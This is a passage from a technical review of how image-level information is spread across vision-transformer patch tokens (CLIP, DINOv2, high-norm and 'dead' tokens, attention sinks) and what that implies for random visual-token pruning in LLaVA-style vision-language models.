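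The most likely explanation is the choice of classifier. Ten photographs per class are few for training a classifier when the token at a fixed position shows an ear in one picture and a fence in the next. The [CLS] classifier avoids this problem because it was already trained on ImageNet. An averaging model's classifier learned only from token averages, so the local content of a single token acts as noise for it. The training data may also have contributed, since Raghu and colleagues trained their encoders on JFT-300M, which is much larger than ImageNet.

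A token that contains the information can therefore still score low in these tests if the classifier doesn't suit it. A high score is better evidence that the information is there, though it doesn't show how the information got there.

### Why the last layer is a special case

Ghiasi and colleagues found that patch tokens stayed local until the last layer. In a photograph of a lizard on gravel, for example, one feature in layer 5 responded to almost every patch of gravel and to none of the lizard. A last-layer feature for shopping carts responded almost evenly across the whole image.

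To see when the global summary forms, they cut [CLS] off from the image for the first 11 of the 12 layers, then inserted a [CLS] vector that was the same for every image and let it exchange information with the patches in layer 12. The encoder still classified 78.61 percent of images correctly, so one round of attention was enough to gather most of the information needed for classification.

That last round has to collect a summary for [CLS], but it applies the same weights to every token, so the patch tokens can receive much the same summary. Training doesn't prevent this, because the classifier doesn't use the final patch tokens.

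LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, before this step, so the 75.75 percent figure probably overstates what a single one of them would reveal. CLIP's training also uses only the final [CLS], so its last layer plausibly performs a similar step. *microCLIP* (2025) cites an earlier finding that CLIP's second-to-last layer keeps spatial detail that the last layer lacks. Tokens from the last layer would probably be more alike, and a model that read them might be easier to prune at random.

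The experiment with the isolated [CLS] also bears on the layers LLaVA does use. After 11 layers, the patch tokens jointly contained enough information to classify nearly four in five images, whether or not any single token did. A language model can also combine information from many tokens through attention, so random pruning requires only that a random subset of tokens jointly hold the class, not that each token does.

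### The training objective makes a large difference

*SiamJEPA* (Yamada, 2026) measured single tokens in several ViT-B/16 encoders that were all trained on ImageNet without labels and differ mainly in how they were trained. A "student" encoder processes a partly hidden image, and a small network uses its output to predict the token vectors that a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student, produces from the whole image. A second objective, the consistency term, trains the [CLS] vectors from two differently masked views of an image to be similar.

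In one variant, Yamada shuffled the teacher's patch tokens before comparing them with the student's predictions. Each prediction could then be compared with any patch, so the best strategy was to predict content that all the patches shared. Another variant used shuffled tokens for the first 200 rounds of training and unshuffled tokens for the next 250.

To test single tokens, Yamada passed complete images through each frozen encoder, chose a random patch token from the last layer and applied a linear probe to it. The test used 10,000 images and the same random tokens for every encoder.

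| Training | Correct from 1 token | Correct from all 196 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled teacher | 54.2% | 71.1% |
| Ordinary teacher, 85% of patches hidden | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| Ordinary teacher, 75% hidden | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Shuffled, then ordinary teacher | 22.9% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary teacher, 75% hidden, very weak consistency term | 1.8% | 68.2% |

Classification accuracy varies by about 8 points across encoders when all 196 tokens are used, but by more than 50 when only one is. The encoder that was best at classifying whole images came fourth on single tokens, so an encoder can evidently represent an image well without storing the image's class in every patch token.

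Yamada warns that the middle column is better read as a ranking than as amounts of information, because the probe was trained on averages of 196 tokens and a single token is unlike anything in its training. Yamada suggests that tokens in the bottom row's encoder have large components that depend on their position in the image and cancel out in the average. Such a component would greatly disturb a probe trained on averages, but a probe trained on tokens from one position could subtract it as a constant. The 1.8 percent could therefore mean that the class information is present in the token but this probe can't detect it.

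Another probe predicted which of the 196 grid positions a token came from. It was correct for 94.3 percent of tokens with the ordinary teacher and 18.7 percent with the shuffled one, against 0.5 percent by chance. After the two-stage training, it was correct for 72.3 percent. Shuffling the teacher made tokens more informative about the whole image and less informative about their own position, and going back to the ordinary teacher reversed both changes. Tokens can still carry both kinds of information. With the ordinary teacher, where position was predicted correctly for 94 percent of tokens, even a poorly matched probe predicted the class correctly for 30 percent.

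These results show how much difference the training objective can make, but not where CLIP would fall in that range, because CLIP has no objective for individual patches, shuffled or otherwise. Each result also comes from a single training run of a fairly small encoder.

### From one token to several

Tests with more tokens look closer to random pruning, but they reveal less about copying. To see why, write token i as h_i = g + d_i, where g is the average of all N tokens in the image and d_i is the token's difference from that average. If σ is the typical size of these differences, the average of k randomly chosen tokens misses g by about

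σ √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))).

When 16 of 196 tokens remain, the error is 24 percent of the error from a single token. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, it is 12 percent when 64 remain and 7 percent when 144 remain.

The formula holds regardless of how much information attention has spread between tokens. If a classifier can identify the class from the average of all the tokens, it can usually also do so from the average of a moderate random sample, even if no single token contains the class. For example, the accuracy of Yamada's two-stage encoder rose from 22.9 percent with one token to 70.1 percent with 16, where it matched the shuffled-teacher encoder, which had been much more accurate with one token. Murphy's encoder without attention relied on the same effect to classify images from patches that had exchanged no information.

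When 64 or 144 tokens remain, sampling could preserve the gist of the image with little help from mixing. Mixing can still make the sample more reliable, because it pulls tokens towards their average and so reduces σ. But only tests with one or a few tokens can show clearly whether copying has happened.

Averaging also preserves only what many tokens share. A street number that covers two patches contributes almost nothing to g, so estimating g accurately from a sample of tokens doesn't help a model read the number.

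### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, fitted ImageNet probes at every layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, the design of LLaVA-1.5's encoder. In the middle layers, the probes predicted the class better from the average of the ordinary patch tokens than from [CLS], which overtook the average only in the last layers. This suggests that class information builds up first in CLIP's patches, similar to what Raghu and colleagues found in classifiers. But because the probes used averages, they don't show how much class information a single token holds.

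*Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested single tokens, mainly in the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. The paper matched [CLS] to the most similar class name, did the same with one random ordinary patch token, and recorded how often the two agreed. It also averaged the class scores of all ordinary tokens.

| Dataset | One random token agrees with [CLS] | Average of ordinary tokens agrees with [CLS] |
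|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 44.3% | 51.6% |
| PASCAL Context | 36.5% | 53.6% |
| ADE20K | 29.6% | 55.7% |
| Cityscapes | 53.1% | 80.4% |
| COCO-Stuff | 23.1% | 47.1% |

Both columns exclude a small group of unusual tokens, which agreed with [CLS] much more often. Most of these datasets have dozens of classes or more, so agreement of 23 to 44 percent suggests that an ordinary CLIP token often contains information about the whole image, though many tokens still disagree with [CLS].

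Agreement with [CLS] is an imperfect measure of what a patch token reveals about the whole image. If [CLS] yields "table" and a token on a chair yields "chair", the test counts a failure even though both are right. Agreement may be high on Cityscapes partly because every image is a street scene, so [CLS] may give the same few answers repeatedly. The tokens also seem to come from the encoder's last layer, which may have made them more alike than the ones LLaVA receives.

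Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, examined the layer that LLaVA does read. They scored each patch token for the object's class in the same way, by comparing it with the text vector for "a photo of a" followed by the class name. In CLIP ViT-L/14, tokens on the object scored higher on average than tokens on the background in only 4.3 percent of images. The figure was 2.8 to 12.1 percent for various OpenCLIP models of the same size, and 22.5 percent for a small SigLIP model that they trained with a [CLS] token added. For most ordinary image classifiers, it was above 90 percent. For the DINOv2 models, measured at the last layer, it ranged from 41 to 98 percent.

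*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) found the same reversal in SigLIP ViT-SO/14, an encoder without a [CLS] token that many vision-language models use. When a phrase referred to an object in the image, the tokens on that object ranked near the bottom of the image's 729 tokens in similarity to the phrase.

Schaffer and colleagues prove that these results don't imply that the encoders have moved the object's identity into the background. They built a toy model with one attention layer in which a number α scales the value vectors, and showed that [CLS] computes exactly the same, optimal class scores for every α above 0 and every α of −1 or below. The object's token has a higher average score for the object's class than the background does when α is positive, and a lower one when α is negative. This difference disappears as α grows very large in either direction.

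Intuitively, a negative α reverses the sign of whatever passes through attention. A patch token can then store its evidence with the opposite sign, and attention restores the sign on the way to [CLS]. So a low "dog" score on the dog's own tokens may be evidence of a dog, stored in a form that doesn't match the text vector. A projector and language model trained on those tokens could learn to use the evidence with either sign. The measurements from Schaffer and colleagues are a good reason to distrust borrowed classifiers, but they don't establish how far CLIP's image-level information has spread.

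Larger encoders with registers may handle image-level information differently. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) restricted the last attention layer so that [CLS] could draw only on patch tokens or only on registers. In the smaller models, patches alone gave nearly the usual [CLS] output. In the largest, patches alone gave a very different output, and registers alone came closer to the usual one. The patch tokens of such an encoder may still contain the class, but its [CLS] output seems to depend little on them.

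None of these studies reports how accurately a probe can predict the class from a single ordinary token at the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, the figure that matters most for LLaVA-1.5. The available evidence suggests that each token holds a moderate amount of image-level information, which varies between tokens and is well short of a full copy.

### Class information that needs no copying

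Even a well-matched probe can't show whether information in a token came from elsewhere in the image or from the patch itself. A patch of snow, for example, makes a husky more likely and a goldfish less likely. Vilas and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 on images annotated with the main object's outline. The correct class scored highest for 71.9 percent of the tokens on the object and 56.2 percent of those on the background. When they removed the object's tokens at the input, before any attention, the background tokens still gave the right class 38.7 percent of the time.

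So more than two thirds of the background tokens' success remained when there was no object to copy information from. In a simple probing study, all of it would have looked like the result of mixing. The 38.7 percent may be somewhat inflated, because patches at the edge can contain slivers of the object and the gap left by the removed tokens can reveal its shape. Ghiasi and colleagues removed more of the object by blanking out its entire bounding box. The correct class was then among ViT-B/16's top five predictions for 31.6 percent of images, compared with 99.2 percent for complete images. The 31.6 percent is lower than the 38.7 percent even though the latter counts only correct first predictions.

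Copying between tokens still matters in these encoders. When Vilas and colleagues removed the background instead, the success rate of the object's tokens fell from 71.9 to 44.7 percent, so those tokens had contained information from the background. Blocking attention from each patch token to all the others reduced the overall rate from 60.7 to 0.12 percent, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Blocking attention between the patches and [CLS] left the 60.7 percent rate unchanged, further evidence that this kind of content passes from patch to patch.

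A patch by itself contains more information than the fall to 0.12 percent suggests. The encoder was trained with attention, so removing attention afterwards disrupts everything that depends on it. Murphy's encoder, which was trained without attention from the start, still classified most images correctly.

### Readable information and useful information

The object's class is also a small part of what a vision-language model needs. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits. A token that reveals "kitchen" may help a model guess that there is a sink, but it won't reveal the colour of the cup beside it or how many chairs there are. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 64 random tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 15.5 points on POPE, the object-presence test. The loss should have been much smaller if each token carried a list of the objects in the image.

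A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the system uses the information the probe decodes. Vilas and colleagues tested this by fitting ten-example probes to every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, as Raghu and colleagues had done. They then removed tokens in order of how well the probe could predict the class from them, and measured how the encoder's accuracy changed. In some of the inner layers, the probes predicted the class more accurately than the encoder's own classifier did, but the probe scores didn't significantly predict which tokens mattered to the encoder's classification. A ranking based on the encoder's own gradients did much better, and allowed them to remove up to 60 percent of the tokens without losing accuracy.

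The same gap could exist between CLIP and the language model. LLaVA is trained with all 576 visual tokens, so it has little pressure to learn to extract the class from a patch of wall when the tokens on the object provide it more clearly. But the projector and the language model are nonlinear, so they may also extract information that a linear probe misses.

Wu and colleagues' test avoids both problems by using the language model itself to interpret one visual token at a time. If every CLIP token contained a usable summary of the scene, the grass tokens in their baseball photograph should have helped as much as the player tokens, but they didn't. As in Yamada's test, one weakness is that LLaVA's training doesn't include images reduced to a single token, though this affects the player tokens as much as the grass tokens.

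## High-norm, register-like and empty tokens

In many vision transformers, image-level information gathers in a few patch tokens whose vectors are several times longer than the rest. These high-norm tokens are the clearest known case of patch tokens that hold information about the whole image but less about their own patch. They could in principle explain why random pruning preserves accuracy, but that depends on how much the language model relies on them and how often a random subset includes one.

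### The discovery of high-norm tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 encoder, to tokens whose final vectors were about ten times as long as usual. Most vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37 percent had one above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest produced them.

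"Vision Transformers Need Registers" found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their four neighbours before the first attention layer, as patches of sky or wall are. By the last layer, these tokens had lost much of their local content. A linear classifier recovered the grid position of 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 percent of high-norm ones. Reconstructing a patch's pixels from its token was also less accurate for high-norm tokens.

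Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder learns which patches add little, discards their content and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. [CLS] readout is one way that information reaches those tokens. If so, an encoder given registers, which are extra tokens that can store this information, should not repurpose patch tokens. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and an image classifier with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three. LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder has no registers, so its patch tokens still include high-norm ones.

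### Class information in high-norm and ordinary tokens

Darcet and colleagues then chose one random token per image, either high-norm or ordinary, and trained a linear probe to predict the image's class from it. The probe's accuracy on ImageNet was 69.0 percent with a high-norm token, 65.8 percent with an ordinary one and 86.0 percent with [CLS]. The accuracy with ordinary tokens matters more for random pruning, because nearly all the tokens in a random subset are ordinary.

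The gap was very large on some other datasets. The model of a car could be identified from high-norm tokens in 85.2 percent of images, and from ordinary tokens in 10.8 percent. For bird species, the figures were 84.9 and 18.6 percent. One possible interpretation is that ordinary tokens hold the broad class of an object but not its exact type.

Training set size may be a better explanation. Two of the datasets, Places205 and SUN397, are labeled by scene type. On Places205, which has more than two million training images, high-norm tokens beat ordinary tokens by only 2 points (55.1 to 53.1 percent). On SUN397, which has roughly 20,000, the gap was 41 points (78.5 to 37.7 percent). An ordinary token mixes information about the class with local content, and a probe may need many examples to separate the two.

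*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a replication that trained probes for the same encoder on only 200,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy from high-norm tokens was 68.3 percent, nearly the same as in the earlier study, but accuracy from ordinary tokens fell to 50.0 percent. The replication also defined high-norm tokens slightly differently, as the 2 percent with the largest norms in each model.

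The table adds their results for other encoders and a DINOv2-L probe from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025). All figures are ImageNet accuracies from a single token, except the first figure for Swin and PVT. These multi-resolution encoders have no [CLS] token, so that figure uses the average of all tokens.

| Study | Encoder | [CLS] or average | High-norm token | Ordinary token |
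|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2-g | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2-L | 85.6% | 84.5% | 73.3% (central patch) |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINOv2-g | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| | DINOv2-S | 74.8% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| | OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| | DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| | Swin-S | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| | PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 63.5% | 69.3% |

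High-norm tokens usually contain more information about the class than other tokens do, but in PVT they contain less. The difference is small in DINOv2-S, as expected, because that encoder has no distinct high-norm group and its "high-norm" tokens are just the top of an ordinary range. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in encoders well below the size at which Darcet and colleagues first saw them, including OpenCLIP-B. They also found tokens in DINOv2-L that received a lot of attention without having high norms, so a bright spot in an attention map isn't always a high-norm token.

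OpenCLIP-B is the closest of these encoders to LLaVA's. A single ordinary token from it is enough to identify the correct class out of 1,000 in 59 percent of cases. A probe recovered the image position of only 6.8 percent of these tokens, compared with 45.5 percent for DINOv2-g, even though DINOv2-g has many more positions to choose from. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the difference to DINOv2's training, which includes predicting the content of hidden patches.

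This gives some support to the weak form of the mixing hypothesis, since ordinary tokens from a CLIP-style encoder hold a fair amount of class information and little about their location. The earlier cautions about last-layer tokens and about class information that needs no copying between tokens also apply here.

### How the encoder makes them, and where

Jiang and colleagues traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the small network in layer 6 that transforms each token separately. Fewer than ten of its neurons, which the team calls register neurons, produced most of the extra length, and they were active at every high-norm position. When the team copied these neurons' highest activations to a patch of their choice and set the neurons to zero everywhere else, the high-norm token moved to that patch.

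They could also move it out of the patch tokens and into an extra token added after training. In DINOv2-L, this token predicted the class as well as the original high-norm tokens did, with 84.5 percent accuracy. Switching the neurons off instead reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy at naming ImageNet classes by about 20 percent. The encoder therefore needs the high-norm activations, but they don't have to be in a patch token.

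The language model seems to perform as well without high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues applied the same edit to the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and did not pass the added token to the language model. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points. The patches that would have become high-norm probably kept more of their own content, which could have made up for a small loss from withholding the added token.

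Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues bears more directly on mixing. Written words in an image easily mislead CLIP. In a set of photographs with misleading labels stuck on objects, it chose the written label 50.5 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5 percent, close to the 7.6 percent from blanking out the text in the image. If the encoder had already copied the word into many other patches, overwriting the text patches should have left more of its influence intact. But the edit takes effect in the early layers, so it doesn't rule out copying in later ones.

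Where a high-norm token appears depends on more than the pixels in its patch. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch, over the region they share, where the pixels are identical. It measured how far the attention from [CLS] would have to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the distance was 5.4 for high-norm tokens and 2.5 for the others. A small shift in framing can therefore move the image-level content to a different patch.

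Ro and colleagues used the same shift to sort the contents of CLIP's tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder on randomly chosen patch tokens from several CLIP encoders, including the 336-pixel version in LLaVA-1.5. This network rewrites each token as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Most features stayed with the same visual content when the crop moved, but a smaller group jumped around, as high-norm tokens do. By removing each group separately, they found that the stable features mainly carry fine spatial detail and the unstable ones mainly carry scene-level context.

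So CLIP's patch tokens contain both local and image-level information, and the two can be at least partly separated. Stable features outnumber unstable ones, which suggests that local content is still prominent in the last layer. But the number of features doesn't show how much of a typical token each kind takes up, and the few unstable features could be active in many tokens.

### Registers can draw information away from the patches

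Registers solve the problem of long patch vectors, but they also change which tokens the encoder uses to summarize the image. As described earlier, Lappe and Giese (2025) found in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* that the final [CLS] output of the largest DINOv2 encoder with registers depends little on the patches. Consistent with this, they found that the final [CLS] token gave most of its attention to patches in the two smaller encoders, but more to registers in the two larger ones.

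Darcet and colleagues discard the registers at the output, so a language model that receives only the patch tokens from such an encoder could miss part of the image-level information. If random pruning depended on that information, as the mixing hypothesis proposes, it would harm models built on large encoders with registers more than models built on those without.

### Two opposite findings in LLaVA-1.5

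Two studies of high-norm tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B reached nearly opposite conclusions. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found three to five such tokens per image and concluded that they hold a useful summary of the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) concluded that they hold almost no information about it. Both papers call these tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token with little information that receives a lot of attention, so using the term can presuppose that these tokens hold little information.

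Luo and colleagues found that while LLaVA was writing its answer, each high-norm token received 1.13 percent of the attention on average, about seven times as much as an ordinary visual token. To turn single tokens into words, they passed the visual tokens through all the language model's layers and recorded the words it predicted from each. They blocked attention to the visual tokens so that these couldn't exchange information inside the model. In 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, high-norm tokens mostly produced words for the main object, which ordinary tokens did far less often.

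They also trained linear probes on 4,000 photographs, comparing the average of an image's high-norm tokens with the average of five random ordinary tokens. The table shows the probes' accuracy for CLIP and SigLIP.

| Task | Chance | CLIP, high-norm | CLIP, five ordinary | SigLIP, high-norm | SigLIP, five ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten object types | 10% | 86.5% | 51.2% | 85.0% | 64.7% |
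| Brightness level | 25% | 65.3% | 36.1% | 72.2% | 51.5% |
| Number of objects, 1 to 4 | 25% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 59.9% | 49.5% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 34.5% | 28.0% |

High-norm tokens are most informative about the type of object and the lighting, but neither they nor ordinary tokens contain much information about the object's location. A probe given five ordinary CLIP tokens identifies which of ten common objects an image shows only half the time, though a probe trained on more images might have done better.

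In the last test, LLaVA received either the high-norm tokens alone or all the others, on 600 questions from several benchmarks. GPT-4o rated how complex each image was and how much each question depended on the whole scene. With only the high-norm tokens, the model performed well on the questions that Luo and colleagues call global. On questions about details in complex images, it did better without the high-norm tokens. But they defined the global group by low image complexity alone, so the result is about simple images. The comparison also doesn't include a run without an image, which would show how many of the global questions needed one.

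Fan and colleagues averaged the high-norm tokens in each of 1,000 images and found that the averages from different images had a cosine similarity above 0.99. To look for meaning in the visual tokens, they compared each one at the language model's input with the vectors for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The nearest entry for the high-norm tokens was the fragment "igh", regardless of the image. Removing these tokens changed the average score over four groups of benchmarks from 52.7 to 52.8.

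| | Luo and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length threshold | 100 | 75 |
| Layer of CLIP | Second to last | Last |
| How they read words | Pass the token through the language model | Find the nearest word vector at the input |
| Words found | The main object, such as "cat" | "igh" |
| Pruning test | Keep only high-norm tokens, or only the others | Remove high-norm tokens |
| Result | High-norm tokens alone do well on simple images | Removal changes almost nothing |

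The two teams used different thresholds and layers, so they may have studied somewhat different sets of tokens. Luo and colleagues note that high-norm activations are weaker in an encoder's last layer than in its second-to-last. Fan and colleagues may also have removed larger groups, because they selected tokens by their nearest word fragment. Even if the tokens were identical, the pruning results wouldn't contradict each other, because a handful of tokens can be enough to answer an easy question and the other 570 or so can also be enough without them. The two papers do contradict each other on attention, since Fan and colleagues report that the language model gives little attention to the high-norm tokens.

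### Why a cosine of 0.99 leaves room for content

The cosine result looks like strong evidence that high-norm tokens are empty, but it isn't. Suppose that the tokens from two images are

v₁ = s + p₁ and v₂ = s + p₂,

where s is a part they share and p₁ and p₂ are specific to each image. Let s have length 100 and the specific parts length 10, with all three at right angles to one another. Then

cos(v₁, v₂) = 100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.990.

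The cosine similarity is almost 1 even though the two specific parts have nothing in common. A linear probe can subtract the shared part as a constant and easily read the rest.

A specific part of that size is also not negligible. In the OpenCLIP measurements described earlier, Ma and colleagues found an average length of 109 for high-norm tokens and 25 for ordinary object tokens. At a cosine of 0.99, a token of length 109 has a specific part of about 11, nearly half the length of an ordinary token.

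In DINOv2-g, Lappe and Giese found that the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, yet registers strongly influenced the encoder's final description of each image. A few extreme dimensions, similar in every image, dominated the register's vector. The normalisation before attention scales those dimensions down, so attention can use the image-specific ones. They use this explanation to reconcile two earlier DINOv2 studies that disagreed about high-norm tokens in much the same way.

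The same mechanism probably explains the conflicting words in LLaVA. Luo and colleagues found that high-norm tokens strongly activate the same three dimensions of the language model for every image. The search for the nearest word vector compares whole vectors, so this shared part determines the result, which is always "igh". When the token passes through the language model, normalisation and learned weights can bring out the part specific to each image. The high cosine similarity and the meaningless word fragment are therefore compatible with the token holding a useful summary.

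The removal test is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with the LLaVA-Llama-3-8B result from Jiang and colleagues. High-norm tokens in LLaVA's encoder probably contain a coarse summary, but the model can get the same information from the other tokens. Luo and colleagues trained models to use the summary better by giving the high-norm tokens their own projector and adding a step that chooses between the two kinds of token. This raised LLaVA-7B's average on four benchmarks only from 56.55 to at most 56.76, though gains were larger in some smaller models, reaching 5.8 points in one.

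### Attention that belongs to the text

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) weakens the argument based on attention. The study examined ten newer models and defined a visual sink as an image token that lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the language model spread its attention to the image evenly. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2 percent of the image attention in the first and 24 percent in the second. So the language model largely determines whether such sinks appear.

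Language models usually have a sink among their text tokens too, often at the start. Attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another, and Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of visual sinks point in the same direction as the key of the text sink. They removed that direction from the visual sinks' keys in the four strong-sink models whose layers can all attend to the entire prompt. The attention returned to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the predictions for the first word of the answer hardly changed. Before the edit, the visual sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention output.

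The Gemma-4 models are an exception. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to nearby tokens, and the text sink is too far away to attend to. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but they also pass on content that the model uses, so editing them changed its predictions more.

High attention is therefore weak evidence that a visual token matters to the answer, at least in models like the first four. But the results don't settle the dispute about LLaVA-1.5, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. Their edit also left the sinks' content in place. Sinks that form in the language model aren't necessarily the encoder's high-norm tokens. Luo and colleagues found both kinds in LLaVA-1.5, with different extreme dimensions. When Fan and colleagues removed the language model's own sinks from LLaVA-1.5 as well, the average stayed at 52.7 and the attention moved to text tokens, as in the newer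 models.

### Dead tokens and sparse meaning

Fan and colleagues found a much larger group of unnecessary tokens, which they call dead. These make up about 30 percent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. They are nearly identical within an image and across images, but they receive little attention. Dead tokens and sinks together make up about 40 percent of the visual tokens, and Fan and colleagues call the other 60 percent alive. Dead tokens become a distinct group late in the CLIP encoder, around layer 21 of 24.

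To test whether the model needs the dead tokens, they deleted all of them, and in a separate run deleted the same number of other tokens at random.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many others | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

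Nearly all of the improvement from removing dead tokens comes from locating objects. Without the scores for locating objects, the three averages are 52.2, 52.3 and 50.6. The difference between dead and other tokens is smaller but remains.

This counts against the strong form of the mixing hypothesis, because interchangeable tokens would have given the same result in both runs. Dead tokens may still contain image-level information. Their cosine similarity across images is about 0.98, which is compatible with some image-specific content, as 0.99 is, and removing them shows only that the other tokens suffice. Giving the model only dead tokens would test this more directly.

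Fan and colleagues also used their word search to estimate how many tokens carry the identity of an object. Of the tokens inside the box around a labelled object, only about 2 percent had the object's name among their nearest words at the input to the language model, rising to around 10 percent after its seventh layer. Among all visual tokens, the share never exceeded 7 percent. They suggest that random pruning works because of this sparsity, since removing most tokens loses little information. The mixing hypothesis gives the opposite explanation, that random pruning works because most tokens carry useful information.

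Sparsity is a weak explanation for why random pruning works, because random pruning doesn't distinguish empty tokens from useful ones and deletes both at the same rate. If an object covers 100 patches and 2 percent of them carry its identity, two tokens matter. By the earlier formula, a random 144 tokens include at least one of the two only 44 percent of the time, and a random 64 only 21 percent. Accuracy on questions about objects should then fall much further than it does. More likely, the word search misses most of what the tokens contain, since LLaVA's training doesn't require a token that helps the model recognise a dog to lie near the vector for "dog".

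Their test with single patches suggests that one token can contain a lot of information. They made 70 images in which an object or some text fits exactly inside one patch, surrounded by plain padding, and asked LLaVA about it. The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of those it also got the colour and number right. It could read some four-letter words, such as "Jack", but failed on short strings like "tT" that the language model splits into several pieces.

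The padding tokens were also in the input, so the model may have taken some of the answer from copies there. Its mistakes about colour show that the surroundings influenced its answers. In one image, recolouring a small digit "9" didn't change the answer, but recolouring the background did. Either the encoder had mixed the background colour into the digit's token, or the language model took the colour from the padding. A random selection of 144 tokens includes any given token only a quarter of the time, so random pruning usually loses content that stays in a single token.

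Dead tokens also make it harder to explain why random pruning matches attention-based pruning. If 60 percent of the tokens are useful, a random 64 contains about 38 useful ones. A score that only avoided dead and sink tokens would keep 64 useful ones, as many as random pruning gets by keeping 107 tokens. Attention scores should have at least part of this advantage, because dead tokens receive little attention. If they do, something else about the scores must cancel it.

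### How often random pruning keeps a high-norm token

The earlier sampling formula gives the chance that a random subset of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens includes at least one high-norm token.

| High-norm tokens in the image | 144 kept | 64 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 30% |
| 4 | 68% | 38% |
| 5 | 76% | 45% |

With 64 tokens kept, 62 percent of random subsets therefore contain no high-norm token at all. Yet in Wen and colleagues' tests, random pruning at that size retained 89.1 percent of LLaVA's accuracy. Suppose, generously, that every subset with a high-norm token performed as well as the full model. If r is the average retention of the other subsets, then

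0.38 × 100% + 0.62 × r = 89.1%,

which gives r of about 82 percent. The same calculation for 144 tokens gives 84 percent. Most of the retained accuracy must therefore come from ordinary tokens, from the text of the question or from guessing. High-norm tokens could account for some of the remainder, though the removal tests suggest that their share is small.

High-norm tokens are an even less likely cause of parity. If they were essential, a method that reliably kept them would beat random pruning, which usually loses all of them when only 64 tokens are kept. Luo and colleagues' measurements suggest that attention scores would tend to favour high-norm tokens, but FastV's attention-based selection scored 11 points lower than random pruning with 64 tokens.

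Fan and colleagues found no comparable clusters of near-identical tokens in three newer models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 also retain less of their performance under random pruning, as one would expect if fewer of their tokens are expendable. Yet FastV and random pruning still mostly performed equally well on those two models, so random pruning can match FastV without such clusters.

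## What happens when the object's own tokens are removed

High-norm tokens explain little of the accuracy that survives random pruning, so if copying explains it, the copies must be in ordinary tokens. One test is to remove the tokens that cover an object and see whether the model can still name it. Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a desk, and the encoder has copied the cup's identity into the tokens for the desk, the wall and the window. The model should then still report a cup when the cup's own tokens are replaced after the encoder has finished. If it doesn't, the other tokens did not hold the cup's identity in a form the model could use.

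Replacing the cup's tokens at the input of the language model can test whether the encoder has spread information about the cup to other tokens, because any such information would remain in them. Painting the cup out of the photograph would not test this, because the encoder would never receive the cup.

### Small objects in LLaVA-1.5

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They chose photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects. Each chosen photograph had fewer than four labeled objects, including one that appeared only once and covered about 2 to 4 percent of the picture. To exclude photographs where the model could guess that object from context, they covered it with noise and kept the photograph only if the model identified the object in the original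 but not in the noisy version.

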